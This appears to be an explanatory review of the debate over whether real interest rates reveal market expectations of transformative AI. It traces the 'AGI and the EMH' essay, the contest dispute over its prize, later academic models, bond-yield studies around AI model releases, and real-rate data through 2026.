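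The essay may have been better able to sway judges who started with higher estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043. In March 2023 the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Chow and colleagues had calculated the effect on interest rates at those same two figures, which were the Future Fund's thresholds, though neither they nor the judges are known to have compared the two sets of numbers. Under the essay's model, a judge at 10% would expect AI to raise the 30-year real rate by only half a percentage point, which is too little to detect, so low rates gave that judge almost no reason to change the estimate. A judge at 45% would expect a rise of about three points, and would have had to either lower the estimate or conclude that investors were wrong.

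The comparison is rough, because the judges were estimating when AGI would arrive, while in the model an aligned AI brings explosive growth immediately. A judge who expected AGI by 2043 but a slower boom would expect a smaller rise in interest rates. On the contest's second question, where the judges' estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%, they could learn very little from interest rates, since the chance of misalignment hardly affects the model's result.

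Open Philanthropy's timelines have also drawn criticism for being too long. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the foundation had based its funding on a median estimate of at least 30 years to AGI. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial money. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that people close to the foundation had generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's 2020 report did. The researcher Matthew Barnett defended a median of about 2050 for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. The exchange was about views from before ChatGPT and did not discuss "AGI and the EMH".

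### The dispute over the award

The choice of "AGI and the EMH" surprised several readers of the announcement. Mowshowitz said he would stand by his January rebuttal "almost verbatim" and was confused that the judges had rated the essay so highly. He had not thought to enter the rebuttal in the contest and now regretted it. One commenter thought a rebuttal should have won, because it would have warned people unfamiliar with trading against inferring AI timelines from securities prices.

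Another commenter, Daniel Eth, objected that it was "unbelievably obvious", without any study of interest rates, that markets were not expecting AGI in the next few decades. If they were, he argued, AI shares would be far more expensive and analysts would at least occasionally mention AGI as the reason. He wondered whether the judges had previously believed that investors took AGI seriously. This criticism applies to only part of the essay. Even if investors' lack of interest was obvious, it was much less obvious whether it should make anyone else doubt short timelines, which was the question the essay's appeal to market efficiency addressed.

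Barnett replied to Eth that even theories that seem obvious should be tested against precise predictions, and that the essay was valuable for attempting such a test. He was less sure that the prediction was right, because if news about AI led people to expect much longer lives, or to fear falling far behind richer neighbours, they might save more, which would lower interest rates. He agreed that investors did not expect transformative AI, but ordinary signs, such as how rarely they spoke of explosive growth, had persuaded him more than the essay had.

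Sanders thought it was too strong to call the essay refuted. He wrote that investors did not believe AGI was coming soon and had strong financial incentives to be right, so their opinion was at least some evidence. But it was far from conclusive, he wrote, given how badly the market had recently mispriced Nvidia and other chip companies.

Sanders's own losing entry, written with Ari Allyn-Feuer, was *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of the many steps they considered necessary and arrived at 0.4%. In their last appendix they also used interest rates and other asset prices, but they called public markets only "weak" evidence. They also looked at decisions by people closer to the technology, including hiring at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the valuation of the AI developer Anthropic.

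Sanders explained the reasoning in a comment. Suppose AGI would double the world economy for ten years, and a company has a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gain. With world output at roughly $100 trillion a year, the extra output over the decade is $1,000 trillion, and the company's chance at a share is worth about $10 trillion. Spending, hiring and valuations at the leading AI companies were all far too small to match that figure. This approach partly avoids the objection that bond traders had never thought about AGI, because executives at these companies had. But a company might also hold back because it cannot raise the money or, as Sanders acknowledged, because spending more would not bring AGI sooner or win it a larger share of the market.

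Other losing entries had argued in the opposite direction. One reader recommended an essay by Marius Hobbhahn, who disagreed with parts of Cotra's method and argued that people who relied on it should give more weight to short timelines. The essay had received one comment.

Stein-Perlman, who had been sceptical of contests from the start, considered "AGI and the EMH" very weak evidence even if its reasoning was basically right. He said he would normally have kept this criticism to himself, but he feared that Open Philanthropy's high status would lead people to defer to its choices or add the winning essays to reading lists despite the disclaimer. Another commenter blamed effective altruists for deferring too much, rather than the contest. Stein-Perlman replied that a prize is normally a sign that work deserves attention, and that some of these winners deserved less than their prizes suggested.

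Mowshowitz thought the winning essays were harder to use because the judges had not said which points they found useful and which they rejected. He expected much of the work by entrants and judges to be wasted as a result. He wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* because Pope's essay had won first prize, and he asked Open Philanthropy and others whether the response had helped them. He did not plan to respond to the four essays that had won second and third prizes unless the feedback was unexpectedly good.

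## The academic paper and later tests, November 2023 to December 2026

### From essay to working paper

About a month after the prize announcement, Chow and colleagues added a note to their forum post saying it was now an academic paper, with a different emphasis and new evidence. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) left out the essay's advice to borrow or bet on higher rates, and concluded only that watching real interest rates is "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines".

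They later changed "asset pricing" in the title to "real interest rates". The newest version, dated June 2026, is still a working paper. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites it as a working paper in its latest revision.

The 2023 draft also moves from the Ramsey rule's single household to models with unequal households, borrowing limits and overlapping generations. In one of them, people cannot borrow and face risks to their own incomes. They save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises rates by as much as it does in the Ramsey rule. This result assumes that personal risks stay the same when growth speeds up, which would not hold in an AI boom that threatened many people's jobs.

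The new data come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues used its surveys from 89 countries to estimate real interest rates. They took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted expected inflation and an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default. As a second measure, they used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. They checked whether real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth, comparing consecutive surveys as well as surveys two and five years apart.

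On average, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of 0.53 points in the real rate. The estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1. In the Ramsey rule, this coefficient is σ, which the essay had set at 1. With σ at 0.53, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 points instead of 28.

The lower σ weakens the essay's model of uncertain arrival much less, because a person who is 190 times richer still values a bond's payment at only about 6% of what it would otherwise be worth. With it, Cotra's timelines would add roughly two and a half points to the 30-year rate instead of about three. It also lowers the model's forecast for a world without AI from 2.8% to about 2%, closer to the 1.6% that investors were receiving at the end of 2022.

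The weak point is that expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates in the regressions on changes, and Chow and colleagues accept that "much else seems to be contributing". To limit the influence of outliers, they dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so applying the estimate to a jump of 28 points goes very far outside the data. In the draft, they promised a test of cause and effect that would use new patents as shocks to expected growth, but they had not finished it. By December 2024 they were claiming that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates, in an abstract reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi, summarizing the June 2026 version, describe a correlation.

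The paper also gives more room to cases in which the theory fails. One is uncertainty. If growth varies in a standard way around its average, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

where V is the variance of growth. People who are unsure about the future save as a precaution, which lowers rates. With σ at 1, a one-point rise in expected growth has no effect on rates if the standard deviation of growth also climbs from 2 to about 14 percentage points. That would be enormous by historical standards, but perhaps not for a technology that might bring either a boom or a slump.

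A second exception arises if people's satisfaction depends entirely on how they compare with others, because a boom that enriches everyone equally would then give nobody a reason to save less. A third is that new goods might keep people wanting more money however rich they become. In both cases the fear of extinction would still raise interest rates.

### Decker's objection

Nicholas Decker made the point about new goods more forcefully in a passage carried by Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, in the January 2025 post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Decker argued that growth lets people buy more of the same things but also gives them things they could not have bought before. Televisions have become both cheaper and much better. If a future dollar buys more satisfaction than a dollar today, people will want to save more, and interest rates could fall before AGI arrives.

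Suppose someone spends $50,000 a year now and expects to spend $100,000 a year in ten years' time. Let the satisfaction from one more dollar, which economists call marginal utility, be q/c. Here c is yearly spending, and q measures how useful extra money is, given the goods on sale. Today q is 1. If this person values the future as much as the present, the real interest rate that leaves them with no wish to save or borrow depends on q as follows:

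| q in ten years | Value of an extra dollar then, compared with now | Real interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no important new goods) | half | 7.2% |
| 2 | the same | 0% |
| 3 | one and a half times | −4.0% |

Better quality does not automatically raise q. The formula comes from a model in which goods that are twice as good count as twice as many goods. People are happier, but an extra dollar is still worth 1/c, so q stays at 1. If consumption smoothing is weaker, as the paper's estimate of 0.53 suggests, better quality does make an extra dollar more valuable. But if statisticians count the improvement as a fall in prices, the payments on inflation-linked bonds shrink to match, and the effect on the real rate disappears. Decker's case is therefore strongest for goods that create a new use for large sums of money. One example, suggested by a participant in the EA Forum discussion,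 is a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. The reply was that the effect would depend on how much the extra years cost and how patient people are.

Another commenter there thought that new goods had historically slowed the decline in the value of extra money without reversing it. The commenter expected new goods from an AI boom to do the same, and expected most investors to agree. On this view, Decker had shown that no one can read investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but low rates were still some evidence that most investors did not expect AGI soon. That seems right, though the strength of that evidence depends on a guess about goods that nobody has seen yet.

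### Models with opposite answers

In a 2024 newspaper column, Cowen had also expected higher rates, but for a different reason. The essay emphasized lower saving, while Cowen expected businesses to borrow more to pay for chips, power stations and other projects that AI made worthwhile. He thought AGI might raise investment by 5% of US output or more, and that real rates would stay higher for decades, until AI had created enough wealth to replenish savings. He called this "more a guess than a prediction".

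Caleb Maresca, who had defended the essay's logic in the 2023 forum debate, gave another reason for interest rates to rise in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). The paper assumes that AI will one day do all human work and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Households that own more capital when AI arrives will receive a larger share, so households compete to build up capital beforehand. Because they all do this, they give up spending without any of them gaining a larger share.

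In this model, interest rates rise even though more saving would normally lower them. The extra saving does lower the return on capital, but a household that lends its money instead of buying capital gives up part of its claim on the future AI workforce, so borrowers have to compensate it. If AI labor is distributed in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without competition for that labor. Maresca used AI timelines from Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, and assumed rapid growth after AI arrives. The result depends on bonds being a worse way than capital to secure a share of AI, since lenders would otherwise need no extra payment.

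A year later Maresca published a model with the opposite result, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carried the abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and fear for their wages, so they save because they expect to be poorer even as the economy booms.

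The two models make different assumptions about who gains from AI and how, so they do not contradict each other. But one economist, starting from the same technology, could derive short-term rates of 16% or almost zero, which is a serious problem for the essay's claim that the direction of the effect is clear. Maresca's second model also weakens the essay's reply on inequality, because in that model the rich do not set the price of safe bonds.

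### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates rather than what their level should be. They reasoned that if bond investors care about transformative AI, yields should move when investors learn something about the pace of progress from a new AI model. The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later.

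The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell again, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders had early access to the models, which might explain why yields fell before the release.

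Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could produce such a pattern by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that the probability of movements this large was 3.9% for windows running from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and 13% for windows of 30 days on either side. A second test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15%.

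They then sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around each one. The median date for the arrival of general AI moved closer for 17 releases and further away for the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, where the 15-day result had a probability of 0.7%. The results changed little when they dropped any single release or controlled for economic surprises and stock market volatility.

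This is better evidence than anyone had in 2023 that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it has limits. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, and the period has only about 800, so the windows overlap heavily, especially in 2025, when 16 of the releases took place. Separating their effects requires assuming that each release has a similar effect. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would have lowered yields by three points in total, but the 30-year real yield rose by about one point over the same three years. Unless other forces pushed it up by four points, either the falls must have faded after the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi followed, or their estimate is too large.

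The direction of the movement is also hard to reconcile with the essay. Using a simple model like the essay's, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. A change in that chance cannot fully explain the movement. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after either event, so their relative price should not have changed, but for longer bonds it did. The model therefore implies that investors took news of faster AI progress to mean that people would have less to spend. Some investors may have believed this, but it would be strange for the whole market to believe it.

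Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including Maresca's. AI might enrich people who save most of their gains. It might also make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, but the price of insurance against a US default did not move as this would suggest. They cite the economist Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This might mean investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it advances.

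If a release caused yields to fall, the fall would show that some investors had changed their minds about something important to the economy, but not how likely they thought transformative AI was before or after the release. If good news about AI lowers rates for any of these other reasons, then low rates are also no evidence of long timelines.

### Real rates since the essay

Long-term real rates have risen since the essay appeared. The table shows the yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds. The later figures come from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, as reported in Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), YCharts' *30 Year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security Rate* (2025) and TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

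| Date | 30-year real yield | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (low point) | −0.44% | Multpl |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | Chow and colleagues |
| December 2024 | 2.33% | YCharts |
| 17 December 2025 | 2.61% | YCharts |
| 11 June 2026 | 2.72% | Multpl |
| 20 August 2026 (auction) | 2.973% | TipsWatch |

The August auction produced the highest yield in nearly 25 years. The yield has risen 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022, slightly more than the essay's model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Even if AI had caused the entire rise, investors would be putting the chance of transformative AI within ten years far below 50%.

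AI probably did not cause the entire rise in real yields. TipsWatch attributes the 2026 increase mostly to inflation from the war in Iran, and also to heavier government and corporate borrowing. Nominal 30-year yields rose too, reaching 5.27% that summer, the highest since 2007, according to DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026).

Some of the corporate borrowing does pay for AI, as in Cowen's mechanism. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that the five largest investors in data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend almost $1 trillion a year by 2027, compared with about $5.5 trillion for all private investment in the US. But housing investment has shrunk as data center investment has grown, so total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy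 since 2018, and the net pressure on interest rates has been moderate.

Households show few signs of the essay's mechanism. Americans are saving unusually little, as the theory predicts, but the economists Horwich interviewed doubt that many people are spending more because they expect AI to make them rich. They point instead to stock market gains since ChatGPT's release, which may be adding 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reported that Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, used reasoning like the essay's in May 2026. He argued that a productivity boom that everyone expects calls for more readiness to raise rates than a surprise one.

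The essay's proposed bet against bonds made money from the fall in their price, whatever caused it. A 30-year inflation-linked bond issued at 1.6% at the end of 2022 would have lost about a quarter of its inflation-adjusted price by August 2026. A short seller would have gained that much, plus interest on the cash from the sale, minus the interest and inflation adjustments owed to the bond's lender. The critics who preferred shares did better, because the S&P 500 rose by 80% between November 2022 and late July 2026. Those who chose Nvidia did much better still, since Halperin roughly estimated in 2025 that it had risen by about 1,000%.

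In a September 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that 30-year real rates had risen by about one percentage point since the essay, but he did not claim this as a success and said rates were still not particularly high. He thought central banks fighting inflation, and probably not AI, had caused the larger rise since 2020 and 2021. He had little faith in models that try to separate the causes, and preferred to watch for a change too large for anything but AI to explain.

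He also conceded some points to the critics of 2023. Markets are worse at pricing distant events, he said, because traders who spot a mistake may have to tie up money for years before they profit. He added that few people in finance had thought about transformative AI when the essay came out, and that more did now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin had inspired the essay, was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion that bet on rapid AI progress, and he expected bond traders to recognize that progress eventually. Halperin thought interest rates had been most useful as a guide before ChatGPT, when few other people were studying the question.

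AI has advanced very quickly since then. By December 2026 it could do many programming jobs that take a skilled person a full day, and it had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The economic statistics do not yet show a similar change. Horwich compared three measures of US productivity up to early 2026 and found no boom in any of them. One had been drifting down since 2024. In 2025 Halperin had found that the average ten-year growth forecast from banks and consultancies was roughly unchanged.

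The companies building AI appear to expect much more. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from technology firms' spending and the industry's forecasts that economic growth will be high, though how high is very uncertain. By the paper's formula, this uncertainty would offset some of the effect of high expected growth on interest rates, so even investors who shared the companies' expectations might not push rates up by much.
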